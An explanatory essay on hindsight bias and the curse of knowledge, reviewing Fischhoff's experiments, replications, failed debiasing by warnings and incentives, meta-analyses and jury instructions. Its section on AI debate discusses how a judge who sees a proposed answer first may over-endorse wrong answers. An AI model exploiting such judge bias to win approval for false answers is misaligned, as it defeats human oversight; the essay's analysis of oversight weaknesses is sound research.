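# Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge when people are warned, and what they mean for judges of AI debate

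## What hindsight bias, the curse of knowledge and AI debate are

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable or obvious after learning it than one would have without knowing it. A football fan shows it by wrongly remembering having been sure of a win. The curse of knowledge is the failure of a better-informed person to reproduce the judgment of someone who lacks the information, as when a teacher cannot see why a class finds a proof difficult. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in medical diagnosis, labour disputes, auditing and court cases, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

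AI debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge, who may be a person or another AI model. In several versions, the judge starts from an answer proposed by one of the systems. Nobody has confirmed that answer, whereas a juror in an accident case knows what happened, but both weigh evidence with a particular conclusion already in mind. If that conclusion makes the evidence look stronger than it is, asking the judge to be careful may not help much. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect.

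### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff began this research as a graduate student. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to an article by the psychologist Paul Meehl about clinicians who felt they had known all along how their cases would end. To test whether learning an outcome has this effect, Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 1975, reprinted in 2003). Some details favored the British and others the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas numbered only some 12,000, but they fought bravely on ground that suited raiding. The older British commanders knew only warfare on the plains, and their officers learned caution after sharp reverses.

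The students assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to four possible endings. They were randomly assigned to five groups. One, the foresight group, read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence saying which ending had happened, a different one for each group. Since only one ending had actually happened (the British won), three of these four groups received a false report. The table gives the mean probabilities from the English-speaking students, 20 to a group.

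| Ending | Foresight group | Group told of this ending | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | +23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | +17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | +15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | +14.7 |

Fischhoff ran this design six times, using a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases as well as the war. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had heard of an outcome gave it a higher probability than the foresight group did, and 22 of the differences were individually significant. The shifts ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8. On average, hearing of an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. For the British victory, the odds rose from about 0.5:1 to about 1.3:1. Unlikely outcomes gained the most proportionally. But only 2.1 per cent of the informed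 students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100 per cent, so most still thought events could have gone another way.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter to the students, who rated the relevance of each of twelve details on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew-speaking groups, the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.78 among those told of a British victory, against 4.28 in the foresight group and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory. A sentence calling the campaign inglorious scored 4.50 in the foresight group and 5.89 among those told of a Gurkha victory. Students changed their ratings just as readily when the ending they were told had never happened. No ending made the passage as a whole seem more relevant.

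A further experiment tested whether people could disregard an outcome they already knew. Eighty students read the passages with an ending attached and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. In 13 of 16 cases, they gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the foresight groups had. The mean shift was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the 10.8 found when participants were not asked to disregard the ending. Their relevance ratings also still followed the ending. Fischhoff concluded that people either fail to notice how knowing the outcome affects them or notice but cannot undo the effect. The data do not distinguish between the two.

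The Gurkha passage, the usual example in accounts of this work, showed little hindsight bias in this experiment. Students told that the British had won gave that outcome a probability of 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent from students not told an outcome. Two of the other three groups rated the outcome they were told slightly less likely than students not told an outcome did, which Fischhoff put down to sampling error. The effect came mostly from the other texts. In one therapy case, students told an outcome gave it 57.3 per cent, against 39.4 per cent from those not told.

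In the last experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Guessers who knew an ending overestimated those students' foresight in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average.

Later attempts to replicate this work had conflicting results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues (2021), who repeated the experiment with the instruction to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between the groups; an exploratory pooling of all comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its title is so similar to the Brazilian study's that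 the two may be the same project. Researchers have found hindsight bias with many other materials, so its existence does not depend on these few short passages, but its size with any particular text is much less certain.

### The curse of knowledge

People in economic life also often have to guess what uninformed people think. For example, a seller who knows a car's defects has to estimate what a buyer who doesn't know them will pay. Economic models usually assume that the seller can do this accurately. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) argued in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* that people systematically cannot. They cited Fischhoff's results as earlier evidence and defined the failure precisely.

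Let X be the quantity that people are forecasting. Let I₀ stand for what the less-informed person knows and I₁ for what the better-informed person knows, which is all of I₀ and something more. The best forecast from the smaller set is E(X | I₀). Someone who holds I₁ and has to predict that forecast should leave the extra information out, since it cannot influence a person who does not have it. Probability theory calls this the law of iterated expectations:

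E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

Under the curse of knowledge, the prediction slides towards what the better-informed person would forecast:

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

The weight w measures how strong the curse of knowledge is. At w = 0 there is no curse, and at w = 1 people act as if everyone else knew what they know.

To estimate w, Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings per share of eight companies from analysts' reports. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in, and had to estimate the first group's average prediction. Suppose the average prediction was $4.00, the actual figure was $5.00, and an informed student's estimate was $4.60. That estimate is 60% of the way from the average prediction to the actual figure, so w is 0.6.

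One of the reports suggests how this can happen. Diamond Shamrock had earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and according to the report, an acquisition had reduced that figure by about 30 cents. Earnings then rose to $3.66. To a reader who knows this, the 30 cents stands out only because it explains the rise, much as the officers' caution stood out to students who had heard of a British victory. The reader may then feel that anyone would have spotted the 30 cents and added it back, even someone who didn't know that earnings would rise.

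The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge is a 1990 experiment by Newton, summarised in the textbook chapter *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge*. "Tappers" received a list of 25 well-known songs and tapped out the rhythm of one of them, and "listeners" tried to name the song. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise 50 per cent of the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120, or 2.5 per cent. The tappers knew the tune, while the listeners heard only knocks. We can't tell from these percentages how much of the gap is due to the curse of knowledge and how much to ordinary optimism about one's own tapping, but it is large enough that both could have contributed.

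The two biases overlap so much that Bernstein and colleagues list the curse of knowledge among the other names for hindsight bias, though they note that some researchers keep them apart. It is useful to distinguish them by whose view a person is trying to recover. In hindsight bias, people try to recover their own view, either one they held earlier or the one they would have held without knowing the outcome, while in the curse of knowledge they try to recover the view of someone less informed. People seem to approach both tasks in much the same way. In Fischhoff's data, what students attributed to uninformed others resembled what they attributed to their own uninformed selves. The curse of knowledge also doesn't require an outcome, since knowing something as simple as the title of a song is enough to produce it.

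### How researchers measure the bias

Most experiments on hindsight bias use one of two designs. In one, the memory design, the same people judge twice. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used it to study students' predictions about President Nixon's upcoming trips to China and the Soviet Union. The students estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

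The design works for plain facts too. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a study in which people who had learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia remembered being more confident of that answer than they had been. For numerical answers, Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a person who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and later recalls having guessed 80. To distinguish bias from poor memory, researchers include control questions whose answers the participants never learn. On those questions, recall errors scatter in both directions instead of leaning towards the truth.

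In the hypothetical design, one group judges the material without knowing the outcome, and a separate group learns the outcome but is asked to answer as if it had not, so nobody has to recall an earlier judgement. Hindsight bias is the second group's mean (the hindsight mean) minus the first group's (the foresight mean). Suppose that 50 people read a patient's file and estimate the chance of a complication at 30 per cent on average. Another 50 read the same file, learn that the complication occurred, try to disregard it, and average 42 per cent. The hindsight bias is 42 − 30 = 12 percentage points. A result of zero would mean that the informed group had disregarded the outcome completely, and a negative result would mean a reversed bias.

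Nobody in the example gave both judgments, so the 12 points are a difference between groups, and we cannot tell from them whether any one reader of the file erred. What such a difference measures also depends on what the informed group was asked to do. In Fischhoff's first experiment nobody told the students to ignore the ending, so the 10.8 points measure the influence of outcome knowledge in general, while the 9.2 points measure the influence that remained when people tried to remove it.

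### Three components that can come apart

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias, which researchers long treated as one thing, into three kinds. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, things had to turn out as they did. Foreseeability is the belief that one knew or could have known what was coming. A person can show one of these without the others. For example, someone may believe that a company's collapse was inevitable and still insist that nobody could have foreseen it.

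Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, measured all three in the same people. In the study, 46 younger adults, aged 18 to 30, and 45 older adults, aged 64 to 90, listened to 16 everyday scenarios about, for example, health, travel and family. They first heard each scenario without its ending and rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how well they could foresee the ending, how far the circumstances already determined it, and whether they expected it to be good or bad. Then they heard the scenarios again with a good or a bad ending, rated how foreseeable and inevitable that ending had been, and tried to recall what they had expected.

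After hearing the ending, participants remembered their expectations as 7.2 points closer to it than they had been. This is ordinary hindsight bias, and the older adults showed more of it. The other two measures moved the opposite way, with foreseeability falling by 12.6 points and inevitability by 8.5, so participants also found the ending more surprising than they had thought it would be. Both measures fell similarly in the two age groups, and fell further after bad endings.

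Groß and Bayen suspect that the scenarios gave people too little information to explain the endings. That fits other evidence that outcomes seem more inevitable when people have a good causal explanation for them. It also means that little can be learned about the other components from a study of one. Studies of distorted memory are therefore a poor guide to how a person will judge the strength of the evidence for an answer.

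### Learning from an outcome, and other biases

Some of the change in people's judgement after they learn an outcome is simply learning. Roese and Vohs describe a doctor who missed a tumour in an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumour plainly, and a second doctor testifies that the first should have seen it. On this view, it is sensible to use the later X-ray to make a present decision about the patient's treatment, but using it to judge the past, as proof of what the first doctor should have noticed, is hindsight bias.

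The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that learning an outcome can properly change even a person's judgement of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to it. His paper *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* describes a person who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. The probability of cancer after exposure is 0.999 if the step is written one way and 0.001 if it is written the other. Unsure which is right, the analyst settles on 0.5 for someone who was exposed, then learns that this person did get the cancer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first version is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.999, and the analyst's estimate of how strongly the data pointed to cancer rises from 0.5 to about 0.998. The data have not changed, but the analyst is right to think that they were stronger evidence than they had seemed.

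The case is hard because it fits the usual description of hindsight bias but contains no mistake. It also shows that the formula for the curse of knowledge assumes the better-informed person can tell exactly what the smaller set of information supports. Few people could do that for twelve sentences about a war in Nepal, so some of Fischhoff's 10.8 points may have been reasonable. Fischhoff allowed that such shifts could reflect learning, though he doubted that they did. The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues similarly that people who are unsure what they used to think can reasonably recall an earlier 60 per cent as 70.

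Hedden does not defend every such shift, since people can revise their view of the evidence more than the news warrants, or revise it to protect their self-esteem. The word "bias" fits that excess, but a difference between informed and uninformed groups does not by itself show how large it is.

Three other biases are easy to confuse with hindsight bias. Outcome bias, which Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) examined in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, is rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, whether or not the result seems any more predictable. Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, as when someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres tall learns that it is 324 and then remembers guessing 200. It is one possible cause of hindsight bias, but it can also occur with numbers that nobody believes are correct. Confirmation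 bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret evidence as supporting it. It does not depend on knowing the outcome.

### AI debate and the position of its judge

Developers train many AI models by rewarding answers that a person or another model rates highly. This becomes unreliable when the system that produces the answers is more capable than whoever rates them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way around this problem. The hope is that opposing arguments bring out evidence that the judge would not have found alone. For example, a judge who could not write a difficult computer program may still be able to check one input on which a critic says it fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in early experiments by Irving and his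 colleagues, debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately.

Experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. In some earlier studies, the experimenters assigned the consultant its answer, which the system might not have endorsed itself. Elasky and colleagues used a version called open consultancy, in which the system works out its own answer and then defends it. In their simplest comparison, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

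Proposer-critic debate adds one participant to open consultancy. The proposer produces an answer and argues for it. The critic reads the answer, declares agreement or disagreement, and argues for that position. Both speak twice, and in each round neither sees the other's speech before giving its own. The judge then decides whether the proposer's answer is correct. The critic opposes the proposer only when it thinks the answer is wrong, whereas older formats set two debaters against each other and often told each of them which side to take.

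Formats also differ in what the judge can see. In several experiments the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and part of the benefit of debate may have come from the quotations that reached the judge. In the programming and logic tasks of Elasky and colleagues, the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Such a judge can still reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-endorsement, and an opponent reduced it for some pairs of models but not for others.

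Hindsight research suggests one way over-endorsement might arise. A judge who reads the proposed answer first may sort the details of the problem around it, as Fischhoff's students did with the details of the war, and then find more support for the answer than the problem contains. The direct test would copy the hypothetical design. Some judges would rate how well the material supports each possible answer without knowing which one the AI system had proposed, others would rate it with the proposal in view, and the difference between the two means would measure the effect of seeing the answer. Adding an opponent for half of the informed judges would show whether counterargument brings their ratings back towards the baseline. However, Fischhoff's students believed that the endings they read were true, while a judge in a debate has good reason to doubt a proposed answer. That doubt might weaken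 the effect. If it does not, the judge may approve a false answer, which is a more serious error than an unfair view of the past.

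## Laboratory attempts to remove the bias by warning, paying or teaching people

In 1975 Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know how a war or a course of therapy had ended, but knowing the ending still raised their estimates of its likelihood by 9.2 percentage points. His brief instructions did not explain that knowing an outcome distorts judgment, and the students were offered no reward for resisting the effect. Since then, psychologists and economists have tried urging people to concentrate, describing the bias to them, paying them for accuracy and showing them their errors.

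Several of these experiments kept the original request to disregard the answer and added something to it. When a researcher reports that a warning had no effect, this often means that adding the warning reduced the bias no more than the request alone did.

### Pleas and explanations

The best-documented test is in Fischhoff's *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that became a journal article a year later. It covers three experiments with 322 volunteers recruited through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student paper. Instead of stories, Fischhoff used quiz questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur.

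The first two experiments established that the bias extends to plain facts. People who saw a question with the correct answer circled had to estimate what probability they would have given that answer without help. In the second experiment they put it at 64.5 per cent on average, while people who had not seen the answers gave them 54.9 per cent. The gap was widest for questions that mislead most people. Asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese, uninformed people gave the correct answer, Chinese, a probability of 13 per cent, and those who saw it circled thought they would have given it 32 per cent. (The overview by Blank and colleagues has the two answers the wrong way round.)

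In the third experiment, Fischhoff tried to remove the bias. He showed 109 participants 27 questions with the answers circled and asked them all, as usual, to respond as they would have without the answers. To test whether a serious tone alone would change anything, he also told one group that their responses were extremely important to the research, ending with "Please devote as much attention to this task as you can."

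Another group read a warning several paragraphs long. It described the "I-knew-it-all-along" effect, using a question about the meaning of "adaptive radiation" as an example. People who knew the right answer believed they would have given it a probability of about 60 per cent, but people who did not know it gave it 50 per cent. According to the warning, the bias arises because people who know the right answer find it hard to imagine ever believing the wrong one. Readers were told to make sure they had not forgotten any reasons in favour of the wrong answer, to consider how it might have fitted with what they knew, and to be careful not to overcorrect.

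| What people received | People | Mean probability for correct answers | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only (foresight group) | 68 | 52.6% | |
| Answers and the usual request | 39 | 62.2% | 9.6 |
| The same, with the plea | 34 | 61.8% | 9.2 |
| The same, with the warning | 36 | 63.1% | 10.5 |

The people who read the warning showed slightly more bias than those who did not. They did a little better on the wrong answers, which informed people tend to rate too low, with a bias of 7.6 points compared with 8.3 without the warning. Fischhoff also noticed that, among wrong answers, the warning seemed to help most where the bias had been largest. He found this only by searching the data afterwards. It may be a statistical artefact, because ratings of wrong answers were unstable from one experiment to the next, and an item that shows unusually large bias in one group by chance will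 tend to show less in another.

Participants chose their sessions by time and date, so they were not randomly assigned to groups. The warned group went last, to prevent word of the bias from spreading, and the foresight group came from the previous experiment. These weaknesses probably did not hide a large benefit from the warning, but with fewer than 40 people in each group, a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

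Fischhoff thought the failure could mean that his account of the bias was wrong, that it was right but badly explained, or that it was well explained but impossible to act on. He favoured the last possibility, and compared the task to a juror's attempt to ignore inadmissible evidence.

An experiment from the same period, which Fischhoff describes, gives some reason to think that explanation can work. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. After an ordinary debriefing, which revealed that the scores were invented, people still believed they were good or bad at the task. When the debriefing also covered why first impressions persist and how to weaken them, most of the false belief went away. This may have worked because it was a discussion, whereas Fischhoff's subjects read a few paragraphs on a questionnaire. Fischhoff's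 subjects may also have had a harder task, because they had to disregard a true belief rather than give up a false one.

### Fuller information and repeated tests

Twenty years later, Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell gave people fuller information about the bias and more practice, but the bias did not shrink (*No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*, 1996). This suggests that short warnings don't fail only because people need to hear more about the bias or try a second time.

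Pohl later described the record in milder terms. In an overview written with Blank and Musch, he credited warnings with "only limited success", citing the 1996 paper and a 1978 paper by Wood. Wood also asked some people to reconstruct their own earlier answers and others to reconstruct the answers that other students would give. The bias was about the same in both cases, but it grew with each time people studied the correct answer. This suggests that the bias depends partly on how firmly the answer is fixed in memory, which a later warning cannot change.

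### Money for accurate recall

Perhaps people could set the answer aside but see no reason to make the effort. Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, tested this by offering a cash prize. They asked 60 biology students at the University of Constance 88 questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a hundred-mark note. For half of the questions, the students also briefly explained their estimate, for example "as long as my purse". A week later they had to recall all their estimates. By then they had seen all the correct answers, half of them straight after the original estimates and the other half just before the recall test.

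Fifty-nine students provided complete data. Of these, 28 read on the final booklet that the three people with the most accurate recall would each receive 25 marks, on top of the 18 marks that everyone earned. The other 31 could also win the prize but did not know about it.

The researchers measured how far each recalled estimate had moved towards the truth:

bias = 100 × (original estimate − recalled estimate) / (original estimate − correct answer)

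Suppose a student guesses that the note is 15 cm long, learns that it is 15.9 cm, and later recalls having guessed 15.3 cm. The recalled figure has moved a third of the way to the truth, so the bias is 33 per cent.

Students who knew about the prize showed less bias, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Writing down a reason helped much more. The average bias was about 12 per cent for estimates without a reason and 3 per cent for those with one. Among students who did not know about the prize, bias was larger when the correct answer had arrived just before recall. Knowing about the prize removed this difference but did not affect estimates that already had a written reason.

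Hell and colleagues think that money makes people search harder for a faint memory, but that people find a strong memory without a prize. The students learned about the prize only at the recall stage, so it could not have affected how well they stored their estimates.

The incentive was modest, since with three winners among 59 students the average expected gain was about 1.3 marks. The contest may also have distracted some students. In *Prejudices about Bias*, Fischhoff (1985) notes that reward schemes can make participants compete with each other in ways unrelated to the task. He also reports finding no consistent improvement when he reviewed published attempts to fix experiments on hindsight bias and overconfidence, for example by raising the stakes.

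Writing down reasons may not help in other tasks. The students in Constance were trying to remember an estimate they had made earlier. Hell and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Davies, in which people read descriptions of psychology experiments and some wrote down their thoughts about possible results. Two weeks later, they judged how likely the actual results had been, as if they did not know them. The notes did not reduce the bias. These people had not estimated how likely the results were before learning them, so they had no earlier estimate to remember.

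Hasher, Attig and Alba (1981), in *I knew it all along*, did disrupt the bias by convincing people that answers they had been given were mistaken. This worked only in their second experiment. In the first, the retraction was unconvincing and the bias appeared as usual. Because the bias could be disrupted, the earlier judgment had evidently not been erased. But disregarding an answer is much easier for people who think it is false than for people who still believe it, so this result is weak evidence about whether warnings work.

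### Traders who lose money by using what they know

Camerer and colleagues used payment differently, by setting up a market in which traders lost money if they let the true answer influence their prices. None of the traders heard a description of the curse of knowledge, but one comparison group received feedback on their errors.

The 51 students who made the original forecasts for the eight companies earned a dollar for each forecast within 10 per cent of the actual earnings. Two months later, two groups of nine other students, all of whom had been in market experiments before, saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in. Each trader received two certificates for each company in each trading session, along with $50 in cash to be repaid at the end. A certificate paid a dividend equal to the average forecast the 51 students had made for that company, regardless of what the company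 had actually earned.

The company in the earlier example had an average forecast of $4.00 and actual earnings of $5.00, so each certificate is worth $4.00. A trader under the curse of knowledge, who thinks that most forecasters must have seen the higher earnings coming, may value it at $4.60 and would lose 50 cents by buying at $4.50. A trader who can disregard the $5.00 will gladly sell at that price. The rules even allowed traders to sell certificates they did not own and pay the dividend on them later. The instructions explained how the dividend worked and that the forecasters had not seen the actual earnings.

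The students traded by calling out offers to buy and sell, in two four-minute sessions for each company. They also wrote down their own estimate of the average forecast before, between and after the sessions, and earned 25 cents if it was within 10 per cent. Camerer and colleagues used these estimates to calculate w, the strength of the curse.

For comparison, 32 business students at the University of Chicago made the same estimates without trading and earned a dollar for each accurate one. Only 13 of them learned the true average forecast after every guess. Another 31 Chicago students estimated the average forecast without seeing the actual earnings. Their guesses scattered evenly around the right figure, which shows that the task itself did not bias estimates upward or downward.

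The 32 informed students were biased towards the actual earnings, even though they were paid for accuracy. Feedback did not reduce the bias. Students who received feedback did better on some companies and worse on others, with no overall difference between the groups.

One possible reason is that eight companies gave students few chances to learn. Another is that actual earnings were above the average forecast for some companies and below it for others, so a student who had guessed too high on one could not simply guess lower on the next. Students had to learn the more abstract lesson of moving their estimates away from the figure in the box. Camerer and colleagues also suggest that hindsight bias can make feedback less useful in general, because people who remember their predictions as closer to the outcome than they were see less to correct.

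Trading reduced the bias. By the end, the traders' estimates showed about half as much bias as those of the students who worked alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The bias in prices was also smaller in the second session than in the first in 11 of the 13 comparisons that the researchers could make.

Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the less biased traders, who traded more actively. Excluding the median trader, those with below-median bias made 55.8 per cent of the bids, offers and acceptances, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone had been equally active. Traders also had a fair idea of how they ranked for accuracy. Their guesses correlated with their actual ranks at 0.58 in one market and 0.78 in the other, but they guessed after trading ended, when they had already seen how they had done.

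An excess of 5.8 percentage points seems small for a change of this size. Hearing other people's prices may also have helped. A trader who values a certificate at $4.60 and hears several others offer to sell at $4.20 has a reason to reconsider, no matter who is most active. The comparison is also imperfect because the traders came from a different university, had experience with market experiments, and estimated each average three times. It is reasonable to conclude that something about the market reduced the curse, but not that trading alone cut it by exactly half.

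### When feedback does teach people

Feedback works better on some other judgments. Fischhoff's 1985 essay gives the example of American weather forecasters, who learn promptly whether it rained and whose employer rewards them for admitting uncertainty. When they say the chance of rain is 70 per cent, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. But they make these forecasts before they know the weather, so they are skilled at predicting an outcome rather than at setting aside one they already know.

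Even a few rounds of feedback can improve a judgment if the feedback is directly about that judgment. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) trained people to predict how well they would remember. Participants in an online task moved numbered circles in order and had to remember special instructions for some of them. They could rely on memory for full points or set reminders and earn fewer points. During practice, some participants predicted their memory performance and then saw how well they had done. After five such trials, their predictions were more accurate and they made better choices about reminders. This improvement appeared with 164 participants and again with 416. Making predictions without feedback did not help.

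This training concerned people's confidence in their own memory and not hindsight, so it leaves open whether similar feedback would reduce hindsight bias.

### What the pooled studies add

A single experiment with a few dozen people can miss a modest benefit. Two meta-analyses give a broader view by combining the results of many studies.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment people gave, which they call small. With groups of equal size, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0 and 27 per cent of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome.

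Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average bias of 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If judgments follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of those who do not.

They also compared studies by whether the researchers had tried to change the bias. Effects were significantly larger in studies where researchers tried to increase the bias than in studies where they left it alone, but were not smaller where they tried to reduce it. This is the widest evidence that attempts at correction tend to fail. However, it covers corrections of every kind, including exercises in which people list reasons for other outcomes, so averaging could hide a useful method among several useless ones.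 The studies also differed in many other ways. If researchers tend to test remedies on material that produces a strong bias, a remedy that works could still leave an effect of ordinary size.

Both meta-analyses found a larger bias with general-knowledge questions, and Guilbault and colleagues found a smaller one with real events and case histories. Fischhoff's warning and the prize in Constance were both tested on general-knowledge questions, so the warning's failure is weaker evidence about someone who reads a long case file. That reader's bias may be smaller, but the file also has more details to reinterpret.

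*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's 1975 test of asking people to ignore an ending they know. It also repeated a study from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), in which people learned the result of a scientific experiment and then judged how likely it was to occur again. In this second study, with 608 participants, Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

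Replications of the 1975 test conflict. The same request left a bias of 0.60 in one sample but only 0.12 in the one Seda and colleagues tested, so researchers cannot judge a new warning by comparing its results with a figure from an earlier study. They need a group that reads the same material at the same time without the warning.

### How strongly the bias resists warnings

Researchers describe the failure of warnings in slightly different ways. Fischhoff reports "no discernible effect" in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, but "little effect" a few lines later, in a statement for general readers. Blank and colleagues describe "limited success", which allows for some benefit.

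Adding a description of the bias to a request to disregard the answer reduces the bias by close to zero on average, according to the best estimate. Fischhoff's third experiment and the work of Pohl and Hell both suggest this. The request alone may reduce the bias a little more, although in Fischhoff's 1975 experiments any benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who had first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it a lower probability when they were then asked for a foresight judgment. People may therefore use the outcome partly because they think they are supposed to.

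A partial reduction in the bias would be hard to detect. If the bias is 0.39 standard deviations and a warning halves it, then by the usual calculation an experiment needs about 410 people with the warning and 410 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. If the warning removes only a quarter of the bias, the experiment needs about 1,650 people in each group. Fewer are needed when each person answers many questions, as Fischhoff's participants did, but only 36 people read his warning. His experiment would probably have detected the removal of nearly all of the bias, but it could have missed a reduction of a quarter.

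## Instructions to jurors and trial judges to disregard the outcome

Courts give jurors much the same task that Fischhoff gave his students, but the jurors' answer decides who pays for an accident or who keeps a patent. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, given what the defendant knew or should have known before the harm occurred. Yet the jury hears the case only because the harm did occur. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) gives the example of a New Jersey court that in 1931 penalised the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the crash of 1929. The court said that even the general public had known that a crash "was almost sure to occur".

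Patent law raises the same difficulty. An invention does not qualify for a US patent if it would have been obvious at the time to a person of ordinary skill in the field, but the people who decide this have already seen the invention. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) describes how the Supreme Court struggled with this in a 1966 case about a plow. The inventor's lawyer argued that the new design worked because it let the plow's shank flex along its whole length. The Court replied that any skilled person who knew the value of this flexing would immediately see how to arrange the parts. But when the inventor came up with the design, nobody fully understood why it worked. Later in the same opinion, the Court warned against slipping into hindsight.

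The Supreme Court has since told those who decide the facts of patent cases to be aware of hindsight bias, in a passage quoted in the legal blog post *Hindsight Bias – In Science & in the Law*. Several researchers have tested whether such instructions work.

### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute recording with slides, telling a story that resembles a well-known American case. The city of Duluth must decide whether to pay someone to operate a drawbridge it has built during the winter, when the river is usually frozen and carries no traffic. An operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river.

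The foresight group heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. The other two groups heard a trial held after the city had decided against hiring one. The river had thawed suddenly in March, a loose barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner sued the city. The same six witnesses gave almost identical testimony in the committee hearing and the trial.

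All three groups applied a formula that American courts often use to define reasonable care. If P is the probability of the harm, L the size of the loss and B the cost of the precaution, a defendant who did not take the precaution is negligent when

P × L > B

A flood would cost $1,000,000 and an operator $100,000 a year, so the operator was a necessary precaution if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. The evidence did not settle whether it was. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years (about 8 per cent), but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector spoke of four or five cases in 40 years but could not recall any specific one.

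Both trial groups were told to judge the probability from the information available when the city made its decision. The trial judge also warned one of the groups twice. Before the testimony, the judge said that the probability might be hard to assess because the accident had already happened, and asked the participants to consider how events could have turned out differently. After the closing arguments, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer also asked this group to imagine that there had been no flood.

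| Group | People | Found the precaution necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing (foresight group) | 25 | 24.0% |
| Trial, ordinary instruction | 26 | 57.7% |
| Trial, ordinary instruction and warning | 25 | 56.0% |

Most participants at the trial therefore condemned a choice that three quarters of the foresight group would have made. The warning barely changed the verdicts, and the warned and unwarned groups' estimates of the chance of a flood did not differ significantly.

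These groups were so small that, by the usual calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 29-percentage-point reduction in findings of negligence due to the warning to a 26-point increase. The gap between the foresight group and the unwarned trial group was 34 points. Kamin and Rachlinski found no sign that the warning helped, but they could easily have missed a benefit of 10 or 15 points.

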